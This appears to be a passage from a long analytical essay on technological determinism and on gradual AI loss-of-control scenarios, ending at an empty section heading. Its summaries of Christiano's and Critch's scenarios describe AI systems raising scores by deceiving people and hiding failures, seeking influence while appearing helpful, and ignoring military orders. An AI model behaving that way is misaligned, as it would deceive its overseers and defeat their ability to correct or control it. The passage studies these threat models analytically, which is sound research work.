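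Dafoe had started a doctorate at Cornell, in a department known for STS, hoping to explain long-run trends in history. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that people in the department called this technological determinism and said nobody serious believed it. Bimber had wanted to drop the term, but Dafoe kept it as the name for a family of claims that give more weight than constructivism does to technology's independence from people's wishes or to its power to shape society.

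These claims leave people with different amounts of control. One is that people pursue political goals through design. Dafoe's example is the straight boulevards of Paris, which made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. The government that built them achieved its goal at the rioters' expense. Other claims concern Hughes's momentum and Winner's unintended consequences. Dafoe was most interested in claims about trends that last for centuries, which seem to depend least on anyone's decisions.

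### Tides and ripples

Dafoe noticed that researchers who study people and events up close usually reach constructivist conclusions, while those who study long periods usually reach determinist ones. He thinks both can be right at their own scale. In the interview he imagines scientists who study waves. Some have shown that wind makes ripples, and others that thrown rocks do. Another has travelled the world and found that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The others would be wrong to dismiss this finding just because nobody had yet explained how the Moon could pull on water.

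The historical trends he compares to tides include societies' growing energy use and the increasing height of their buildings. He also quotes the writer Robert Wright's remark that the deeper archaeologists dig, the simpler the societies they find.

The comparison is a good reason to take such patterns seriously, but it doesn't show what causes them. Deeper layers would also hold simpler societies if people kept useful knowledge and added to it without rivals forcing them to. To show that competition matters, Dafoe needs cases in which people tried to refuse a technology and could not.

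### Through the open door

The historian Lynn White wrote that a new device opens a door without compelling anyone to enter, a metaphor that critics of determinism often repeat. Dafoe accepts it but argues that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

Suppose engineers develop a steamship that can carry heavy guns against the wind. Most countries ignore it, but one builds a fleet. That country can trade and fight more effectively, so it gains wealth or territory. Its neighbours must then build steamships too or lose resources to it, which would make it harder to maintain their own way of life. A century later steamships are everywhere, although most countries would have been content without them.

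Economic pressure can be just as strong, but it takes longer to build. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size. One adopts a technology and grows by 3 percent a year, while the other refuses it and grows by 1 percent. After 50 years, the first economy is about 2.7 times as large as the second. If the richer country spends 3 percent of its output on its armed forces, the other must spend 8 percent to match it. After a century, it would have to spend 21 percent.

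The country that refused is still richer than when it started. It loses its freedom to refuse only if the other country uses its wealth against it, or if its own citizens come to want what their neighbours have. The argument can also fail earlier, because the rivals might all agree not to adopt the technology, the advantage might be too small to matter, or an ocean or an alliance might protect the country that refuses.

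Dafoe thinks constructivists overlooked competitive pressure because wars are rare in the short periods they study. Governments also respond to threats before anyone attacks, which he compares to aircraft designers testing wings in a wind tunnel instead of building planes and watching them crash. He acknowledges that this anticipation makes the theory harder to test. A minister might buy a weapon because a neighbour is a real threat or because of a mistaken belief about national greatness, and the records would look much the same.

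One of Dafoe's own examples shows how easily this explanation can oversimplify events. Britain long had small local power stations, which Hughes thought suited its tradition of local democracy. Dafoe says the country kept them until the Second World War, when they became too expensive and it adopted a national grid. But Parliament had voted for a national grid in 1926, so the pressure of that war can't have been the reason, though cost may well have been.

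### Japan and the American steamships

Dafoe looked for a society that had deliberately resisted competitive pressure, and chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years. In his account, they gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. Japan also had little contact with foreigners. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and demanded that Japan open to trade. He demonstrated his cannon and gave the Japanese white flags to use if he ever bombarded them and they wanted him to stop. He said he would return in a year with more ships.

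About 15 years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration. The new leaders sent people abroad to learn about Western industry, and within decades Japan was a major military power. Dafoe concludes that the Japanese had made a real choice, but one that could last only as long as the Western powers left them alone.

The part about guns is doubtful, given the historian Conrad Totman's objections, but the example of the forced opening doesn't depend on it, because Japan had no steam navy regardless of what happened to its muskets. The forced opening is strong evidence that a society can lose the ability to refuse a technology even when it doesn't want to adopt it.

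Saying that competition opened Japan leaves out the American government, which chose to send Perry. Dafoe could answer that European ships were already active in China, so some other power would probably have come before long. That seems likely, and it makes the explanation structural. Japan was also unusually well placed to resist. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that a country on the Asian steppe would have had to worry about invasion all along. Dafoe says that few cases are so clear-cut, because most societies respond to the pressure before anyone sends a warship. Japan therefore shows that competition can have this effect, but not how often it does.

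### What Dafoe claimed in 2025

Wiblin also asked whether Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, chooses its technologies out of fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a great deal, but said politicians still respond strongly to warnings about falling behind an adversary. By his own theory, countries should now have more freedom to choose their technologies than Tokugawa Japan did, at least while the peace lasts.

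Dafoe remains cautious about how far people can use that freedom to steer technology. Someone who wants to favour a safer technology has to find two workable paths, when companies would pay well to know even one, and then predict where each leads. They can also waste effort on things that would have happened anyway. Safety researchers helped to develop a method of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers, but customers want assistants that follow instructions, so Dafoe suggests that companies might have developed the method without those researchers about two years later. He therefore favours safety work that the market would not pay for in time, and compares it to inventing the seatbelt before the car.

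Dafoe also believes that individuals matter a lot at critical moments, which is partly why he joined DeepMind. This is consistent with his theory, because competition can limit which decisions last without dictating what people decide. It also gives him a personal reason to think working inside a leading AI company is worthwhile.

### "The future of AI is already written"

Dafoe's theory leaves room for choice wherever competition is weak. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) see much less room for it. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that physical limits and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation, to a first approximation. On their account, people will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", and can only delay or hasten them. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their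 essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers.

They start with inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. Engineers in Britain and Germany ran the first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. They also argue that invention follows quickly once it becomes possible. By their estimate, the computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

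In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy objects that lists of examples prove only that independent discoveries happen. Attempts to count them suggest that another team publishes first in about 2 to 3 percent of scientific projects. If that were the chance each year, an idea that one researcher dropped would have a 54 to 67 percent chance of still being unpublished 20 years later.

Multiple invention is more common among important inventions. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. He found that more than one person or team had made some effort at 105 of them, and that 72 had several successes or near-successes. Both writers think problems known to be important attract more inventors, which would explain much of the difference. Few problems are as famous as building more capable AI, so Potter's figures are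 probably the better guide to it. They still fall well short of showing that inventions are inevitable, and a list of successful inventions can't include anything that nobody thought of.

Inventors may also have the same idea because they read the same journals. During the First World War, scientists on each side cited the other side's work far less, and Clancy describes research showing that the subjects they worked on grew further apart each year. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet mathematician, and found that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on similar problems. Inventions can take a long time even when people share their knowledge. According to (Roughly) Daily, Potter has also written about the maser, the forerunner of the laser, whose scientific and technical ingredients were available for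 decades before Charles Townes combined them.

### The Aztecs and the wheel

The essay's other evidence for a fixed order of invention comes from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated fields, cities on a grid, cotton cloth, a concept of zero, and a monarch with tax officials and an army. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a society's problems.

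In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that they left out the wheel. People in Mexico put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals, but Drago points out that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows. The Incas had llamas, but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. Drago's other examples include an ancient Greek astronomical computer, which nobody matched for more than a thousand years, and Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for nearly two thousand.

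Both sides have picked examples that support their view. One could list many similarities between any two large societies, and just as many differences. Neither side has run a fair test, which would choose the technologies and societies first, then count how many of the societies developed each technology.

Drago argues that nobody could refute a determinist who said the Aztecs would have adopted the wheel eventually, because the claim has no time limit. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, finds a similar problem in the reply that only "real" technological civilisations count. In *No True Scotland*, he argues that if we define civilisations as societies that developed certain technologies, it is circular to say that all civilisations developed them. He also notes that Cahokia, a large hierarchical society, had no writing. Maas accepts that recent industrial societies may be a better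 guide to the present, but he doesn't accept that we can ignore all the others.

Events after 1519 support Dafoe better than the similarities between the Aztecs and the Spanish support Mechanize. The two societies could not have become alike by competing with each other, because neither knew that the other existed. Once they met, the Spanish conquered the Aztecs with the help of steel, horses, local allies and smallpox. The conquest brought wheeled transport to Mexico, where thousands of years of separate invention had not produced it.

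### Bans and abandoned weapons

The Mechanize founders argue that people can't easily stop a useful technology from spreading. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, Catholic monarchs censored the printing press but failed to hold back Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the US government tried to restrict strong encryption but gave up within about five years.

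They address two apparent exceptions, nuclear power and human cloning. Governments could restrict nuclear power, they say, because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them. They concede that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but say that it would take decades to give anyone an advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. They conclude that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

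Drago notes that this claim is narrower than the original, and says it is unfalsifiable because its defenders can call any abandoned technology unimportant. That is a real danger, but a researcher could avoid it by asking what governments and engineers expected of a technology before they abandoned it. If they expected a quick and overwhelming advantage and stopped anyway, that would seriously weaken the claim.

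*Paths Untaken* (2022), another essay by Maas, published on Verfassungsblog, lists possible examples of restraint. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped pursuing radiological weapons. Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of restraint or delay, though many still need investigation.

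Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because they remember weapons that exist and forget those that nobody built. This is likely, but a list of abandoned projects can also exaggerate how much restraint there was. Giving up a nuclear-powered aeroplane, for example, took little restraint, and Maas accepts that some projects were too expensive or would not have worked.

The abandoned bomb programmes are harder to dismiss, since everyone knew that the bomb worked. They count against the idea that every country must adopt a powerful weapon. But they don't show that the world could have avoided nuclear weapons, because several countries built them and some of the others could rely on an ally's. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the years just after 1945 as a brief period when leaders seriously discussed preventing an arms race. The main American proposal for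 international control, the Baruch Plan, failed. Some researchers conclude from this that rivals will not think a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead.

AI is a harder case than most of those on Maas's list because developers can make money from it at every stage and no single institution owns it. People do give up particular AI systems, however. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) analyses 91 reported cases, 85 percent of them after the system was already in use, and finds that legal or regulatory concerns played a part in 38 of them. Organisations can evidently withdraw an AI product under pressure, but this is not the same as a country giving up AI, because the organisation can usually buy or build another product.

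### Whether it will exist and how people will use it

The Mechanize founders use cleaning to show how their argument applies to work. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They say the same reasoning applies to almost every job, so machines that replace workers will eventually beat machines that help them. They also predict that countries that refuse to adopt machines that replace workers will fall far behind.

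Drago answers that people have previously changed which technologies can compete. Solar and wind power once cost far more than coal. Governments subsidised them, manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply, and they can now compete on price. Drago thinks that tools for workers could benefit in the same way, because workers will want to stay employed and will pay for help. This is a good reply to the claim that prices determine everything in advance, but it is less convincing as a forecast, because solar power does the same job as coal power, whereas a tool that needs a worker may always cost more than a machine that doesn't. Drago also relied partly on how poorly AI agents performed in 2025, and they have improved a great deal since.

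Both sides have a commercial interest in this debate. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models for individual users. Drago says that if Mechanize's founders really thought automation was inevitable, they would not need to persuade anyone to work on it. But they claim only that others would do it later if they did not, and a company can profit from being early. Their commercial motive is a reason to check their examples, but it does not refute their argument.

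The larger gap in their argument is between what people will invent and how they will use it. *Are technologies inevitable*, a 2022 essay by Clancy, suggests that the main kinds of technology probably appear eventually, but that people can greatly affect their timing, order and details. Those details can matter a great deal. Printers in China used movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it was less convenient for a script with thousands of characters and did not transform publishing there as it did in Europe. Individuals can matter too. Drago mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false. Nobody could have uninvented the missiles by then, but Petrov may have helped to prevent a war.

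*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, makes the same point using the example of the British Empire. Its author thinks that Britain was always going to lose its colonies. But Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people were displaced and hundreds of thousands died. A prediction that the empire would end would have been right about all three countries, but it would have left out how it ended, which mattered most to the people living there.

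Similarly, competition might force the hypothetical hospital to buy triage software, but it would not follow that the software must make the final decision or that managers must use its records to rank the nurses. Competition would force those choices only if hospitals that chose differently lost many patients.

A country's freedom to set its own rules depends on how much those rules slow growth. If a law requiring nurses to make the final decision, together with similar laws in other industries, cut annual growth from 3 percent to 2.9 percent, the country would be about 5 percent behind after 50 years. Most governments could accept that. But if AI raised growth elsewhere to 10 percent a year while one country stayed at 3 percent, economies that started at the same size as that country's would be 2.7 times as large after about 15 years. The Mechanize founders expect such rapid growth. If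 they are right, a country could maintain rules on how people use AI only if the rules let it keep most of that growth.

They argue only briefly that full automation would be good, citing cures for disease and material abundance. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett estimated a roughly two-in-three chance that wages fall below subsistence within a century. Mechanize has answered that people could live on government support, investments and charity. In that case, governments and the owners of the machines, rather than the technology, would decide whether people without wages could eat. Drago doubts that they would be generous to people whose work they no longer needed.

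## Gradual loss-of-control scenarios and the charge of determinism, 2019 to 2026

Drago's doubt that the machines' owners will be generous recurs in several scenarios that AI safety researchers have published since 2019. Earlier writers on AI catastrophe had mostly imagined one very capable system that escapes its makers' control and quickly takes over. In the gradual scenarios, firms and governments hand over work to AI systems a little at a time, for ordinary reasons, until people can no longer change where their society is going. Critics call these scenarios determinist. Whether the critics are right depends on how much of each scenario results from human choices, from incentives, and from the behaviour of AI systems.

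### Targets that people can count

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A campaign can learn how to get Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and seeing which ones work, but it can't learn by trial and error how to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. In machine learning, engineers adjust a system until it scores well on some measure, so the method is much better suited to persuading Bob than to helping him decide.

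One of Christiano's examples is policing. Police chiefs want less crime, but they can only count complaints and reported crimes, so they judge an AI system by those. At first the system might help catch burglars, but later it might improve the figures by hiding police failures and discouraging complaints. Officials can forbid this or choose a better measure, and Christiano expects such repairs to work for a while. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to repair without AI, and the AI that does the repairs also needs a measurable target.

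The second half of Christiano's scenario is about AI systems that seek influence. Developers search through a vast number of possible ways for a system to behave and keep those that perform well. A system that sought influence would also perform well, because doing so would lead people to give it more work. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such a system. If it did, the system might behave helpfully until a war or a cyberattack left people unable to recover from its misbehaviour. There might also be no violence. Military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignored it.

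An influence-seeking system is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call an accident, since nobody intended it. The policing example is more structural, because it requires only systems that get better at the task people gave them and officials who keep rewarding the wrong thing.

### Companies that trade with each other

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) tells a story about competition between companies. Software firms sell a tool that helps managers make decisions. Companies that use it work faster, so the others have to adopt it too. Automated mines, builders and manufacturers begin to trade mainly with each other, and within a few years most of them have replaced all their workers. Goods are cheap and most people are content, but the companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive.

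Critch then retells the story twice, first with the engineers losing their jobs before the managers, then with regulators who try harder. In the last version, governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries relax their rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules too, or lose importance. When people ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

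Critch compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave it. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as fix individual AI systems. He adds that some such processes protect people.

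Critch's three versions explain his idea, but they aren't evidence for it, because he wrote all three endings. He could have written a fourth in which the strict countries agree on a common rule. Competition alone also doesn't explain why everyone dies. A fully automated company could trade in the same network and still do what its shareholders want, which would include preserving the oxygen they need. Critch reaches his ending by assuming that training has given the companies' software objectives that nobody fully understands.

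### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence even if every AI system does the job it was given. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because these institutions depend on people. About 60 percent of American GDP pays for labour and about 70 percent is consumer spending, so firms need people as workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Votes and boycotts matter too, but the researchers think this dependence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

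In this scenario, firms first replace workers with AI because their competitors are doing so. Income then shifts from wages to the AI's owners, and households have less to spend. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits, so they can ignore their citizens with fewer consequences. Meanwhile, the companies use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. AI systems also replace people in culture, producing more of what people watch and read and providing more of their companionship.

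A government that depends on wage taxes for 80 of every 100 dollars of its revenue would lose 40 of those dollars in a general strike that halved wages. If wage taxes later supplied only 10 of every 100 dollars, the same strike would cost it 5.

Kulveit and colleagues support this link with the example of states funded mainly by oil or similar revenue, whose rulers tend to depend less on their citizens. The comparison is reasonable but has exceptions. Norway has remained a democracy through decades of large oil revenues, perhaps because it was one before it found the oil. It also still needs its people to work, so it is not evidence of what happens when a state no longer needs their labor.

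They also argue that a remedy for one problem can worsen another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food without a job. But they now depend for food on a government that no longer needs their work.

Simplified versions of the argument can easily become determinist. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) bases a flowchart on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The flowchart leads from AI capability to widespread use, then to lost jobs, and finally to people who can't afford to survive. It omits the firms, officials and voters who appear at nearly every step of the original, so it shows no one making decisions such as buying software or passing a law.

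### Small failures that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different route, in which many limited harms weaken society until one shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and corporations have resisted the taxes needed to fund a basic income. Faked videos and constant surveillance have destroyed trust, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too distrustful and too busy at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

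Her scenario involves more deliberate wrongdoing than the others, since people launch the cyberattack and make the videos. It also needs several things to go wrong at about the same time, which she calls a "perfect storm". Preventing one of them, for example with electricity grids that could run separately, might therefore be enough to prevent this particular disaster. She answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by saying that the modern world is far more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic spread disruption everywhere, but economies also recovered from it.

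Here are the main links in all four scenarios, sorted by kind.

| Scenario | Human choices | Incentives | Behaviour of AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Officials pick targets they can count, then patch the rules | Institutions already reward measurable results | Systems raise their scores by deceiving people, and some may seek influence |
| Critch | Managers buy the software, and some governments relax their rules | Companies and countries that hold back fall behind | Automated companies pursue objectives nobody fully understands |
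| Kulveit and colleagues | Firms replace workers, and officials hand over administration and policing | Competition rewards automation, and states need citizens less | Systems do their assigned jobs better than people would |
| Kasirzadeh | Attackers and governments misuse AI, and corporations resist taxes | Rival blocs and firms gain by moving quickly | Errors spread from one automated system to others |

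The charge of determinism is mostly about incentives, because they lead different people to make the same choice. None of the four scenarios is determinist in Bimber's strict sense, since markets and governments help to cause the outcome in all of them. People also create many of the incentives. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers face minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions when they hire people, but few equivalent costs when they use AI systems. A legislature could change this difference in costs.

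### Jedlička's objections

Jedlička concentrates on Kasirzadeh's scenario and on *Gradual Disempowerment*. He credits both papers with bringing economics, politics and culture into the study of AI catastrophe, but thinks they use the social sciences superficially and leave out several processes that could send a society down a different path.

One is interpretation. People act on what they believe is happening, and this can change what happens. A sound bank will fail if enough customers think it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, he suggests, it may matter less whether AI caused a round of layoffs than whether the public blames AI for it.

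Beliefs can also lead people to organise, as the Luddites did in 1811 and 1812 and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines did in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to spoil training data, and American screenwriters' demands for limits on AI in 2023. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it.

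He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has a stronger tradition of protecting workers, while China's Communist Party tightly controls both the technology and what people say about it. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be as global and permanent as Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Lock-in could widen these differences, because early decisions about training data or political censorship may carry over into later systems.

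The last process is psychological. According to reactance theory, people who feel that someone is taking away a freedom want to get it back, so a person whose AI assistant keeps telling them what to do may rebel against it. Others may grow fond of theirs. Jedlička cites a study in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away.

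He develops from this the idea of a "social singularity". A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI progress transforms everything. A social singularity would come when people reacted to that prospect strongly enough to redirect AI development, possibly before the technology existed. Their reaction might or might not halt AI, and he accepts that a government that crushed a revolt could end up stronger.

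Jedlička doesn't say how likely any of this is, and he admits he hasn't worked out when each process would be decisive. Several of these processes could also speed up the loss of influence. For example, people who love their AI companions, or owe their jobs to AI companies, will probably vote against restricting them. He gives good reasons to think the future is less predictable than a single scenario suggests, but these aren't reasons to think it is safer.

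### Is resistance really missing?

His most specific charge is that both papers describe only positive feedback, which reinforces a change, and no negative feedback, which counteracts one. A thermostat, for example, provides negative feedback by turning the heating off when a room gets too warm.

Taken literally, the charge of determinism is wrong. Kasirzadeh draws the path to collapse as a zigzag and explains in a footnote that this represents possible local recoveries. In another footnote, she mentions a threshold past which "negative feedback can no longer contain an escalating process", so she assumes that it could before then. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the danger and coordinate to stop it, and they discuss protests, revolution, and institutions that keep each other in check. They also describe a self-fulfilling belief of the kind Jedlička finds missing. People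 who expect AI to take over a skill stop paying to learn it, which makes automation more necessary. For example, a student nurse who expects software to do triage may choose another speciality, leaving the hospital with fewer nurses who can do triage without the software.

A milder version of the charge is fair, because resistance appears in both papers but usually fails or makes things worse. In Kasirzadeh's paper, citizens resist surveillance and their governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues say AI could help a state predict and suppress unrest, and they don't work through a case in which protesters win.

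Christiano, whom Jedlička doesn't discuss, describes more resistance than either. In his scenario, officials repair bad targets, voters push for reform, and some states "really put on the brakes". He expects those states to fall behind economically and militarily.

Critch's scenario depends on negative feedback, in which a country with strict rules ends up relaxing them. Such feedback can keep a system in a harmful state despite efforts to change it. Jedlička therefore needs a more specific kind, a force that opposes automation and gets stronger as automation spreads. Unemployment might be one, if people who lose their jobs vote for restrictions and governments still have to listen to them.

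The researchers can also reply that they were warning of an outcome people could still prevent, as a fire inspector does when explaining how a blaze would spread through a building. Kulveit and colleagues say that people can still intervene, and suggest taxes on AI revenue, mandatory human oversight, and AI "delegates" that would represent people's interests. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of monitoring bodies, similar to the regulators who watch for financial crises. A strict determinist would have no reason to propose any of this. Still, Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, since the more value is lost by following a rule, the more reason firms have to get round it. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. Their pessimism about whether people will manage to steer it is easier to defend than determinism.

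They could add that Jedlička's examples of resistance come from societies that needed their workers. A screenwriters' strike hurts a studio that has no other source of scripts, but it would hurt much less if software could write them. The machine-breakers of 1811 lived in a country that needed their labour, and Jedlička himself says the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived.

His best answer would be that people can act in advance, while employers and governments still need them. That depends on timing, which may work against them. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse before it is complete. If that is right, workers will have the most power when they are doing well and see little reason to use it. Christiano similarly worries that if developers promptly fix every small failure, there may never be a medium-sized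 one that alarms people enough to act. But people don't always wait until they have lost their jobs. The screenwriters made their demands in 2023, when AI could do far less than it can now.

### Assumptions about history

The scenarios also depend on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that such long-range forecasts rest on questions that technical knowledge can't settle. These include whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can sensibly extend a trend, and whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or stall.

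They illustrate the last question with a long dispute between two forecasters. Ray Kurzweil believes technological progress as a whole grows exponentially. Theodore Modis thinks most growth follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The two curves look much the same early on, so past data alone may not show which one growth is following. Modis once fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent. Internet use in the United States has since reached about 92 percent.

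Fisher and Severini also criticise Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, for writing about "technology" as if it had a fate of its own. This is the reification Leo Marx complained about. They warn that if advanced AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced to build it first.

Only some of this applies to the gradual scenarios. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires AI to become better than people at nearly all kinds of work, and competition to keep rewarding those who use it. It doesn't require exponential growth or a sudden leap. AI has advanced a great deal since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, which makes the forecast about capability harder to dismiss. The assumption about competition is a claim about history and economics, and Fisher and Severini are right that computer scientists have no special authority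 on those subjects.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, extend the charge of determinism to people who fear extinction, people who want AI to develop faster and critics of its present harms, arguing that all three groups treat AI's course as predetermined. They chose one text to represent each group, but two of the three don't fit this description well, because both rely on the idea that people can change what happens. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears extinction, wants governments to be able to halt AI development with an "off switch". The Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on present harms, holds that people can refuse a harmful system even if engineers are able to build it.

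### How fast organisations can change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on those improvements. A hospital might install better triage software in a week, then spend years retraining its staff and settling who is liable for mistakes.

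If they are right, people will have more time to organise and governments more time to pass laws. Whether this changes the outcome depends on why organisations are slow. If a hospital keeps its nurses because the software can't handle unusual patients, the nurses keep their bargaining power until it can. If the hospital keeps them only because of their contracts, the delay will end when those run out. New companies may not face the delay, since they have no existing staff to retrain, and this would give Critch's automated companies an advantage.

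Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. A lasting gap would protect some human jobs, but it is also close to the condition that worries Christiano, in which institutions get much better at whatever they can measure and neglect the rest. They recommend institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and someone who believed in gradual disempowerment could agree with both points.

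### The reaction of 2026

Some people have already reacted to harms they only expect, as Jedlička said they would. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg*.

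In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

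Rivals who ask a government to restrain all of them at once are doing what a structural theorist would expect, since any one of them would fall behind by slowing down alone. They may also hope that the rules will burden smaller competitors more.

The waiting period would slow AI development without changing its direction. Suppose a developer finishes a much stronger model every 180 days, and each one helps build the next. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the cycle to between 240 and 270 days. In three years the developer would complete four generations instead of six.

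In September, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. Reason's article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* reports that in November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

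Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Critch's story would lead us to worry about these absences, because a developer in a country outside the agreement can carry on as before.

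Most of these measures apply to the most powerful models and the companies that build them. Gradual disempowerment could continue with models that are already on sale. A hospital director who replaced triage nurses with software would break none of the rules Amodei proposed. Governments would still have to decide what to do about jobs and taxes, though slower progress at the frontier would give them more time.

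### What would show a change of course

Letters and bills show that people object, but to show that their objections have changed the course of AI, we would need to see a company or country give up an advantage it could have had. Suppose a developer finishes a much stronger model and waits the full 90 days to use it, while a rival not bound by the rule goes ahead. If lawmakers kept the rule for several years under such pressure, that would be good evidence against Critch's claim that strict countries must relax their rules or lose importance. His claim would gain support if developers moved their work abroad, or if signatories of the Paris Call dropped their promises because the United States and China had never joined. A delay alone would prove little, since the company might be waiting for chips or trying to avoid a lawsuit.

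Researchers would have to test the spread of AI through the economy separately. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the shares of GDP that go to labour and to AI, and how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems. These figures would be most useful for comparing similar countries with different laws.

Suppose wages make up 60 percent of income in each of two countries, and one passes a law requiring that people make the final decisions in hospitals, banks and courts. If the share falls to 45 percent in both countries over ten years, the law has not protected workers' economic position. If it falls only to 55 percent in the country with the law, and the two economies are still about the same size, the law has probably made a difference without seriously harming the economy. The result would be hardest to interpret if the country with the law kept its wage share but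 became much poorer than the other. Dafoe's theory predicts that it would soon come under pressure to repeal the law, so researchers would have to keep watching to see whether it did.

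## Whether an outcome nobody chose counts as lost control

In the gradual scenarios, managers, officials and voters make one decision after another and end up with a result that almost none of them wanted. A critic can reasonably ask why this counts as losing control, since people chose every step. Social theorists have long debated similar cases in terms of structure (the rules, resources and established arrangements under which people act) and agency (people's capacity to act, and to act differently).

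### Results that nobody intended

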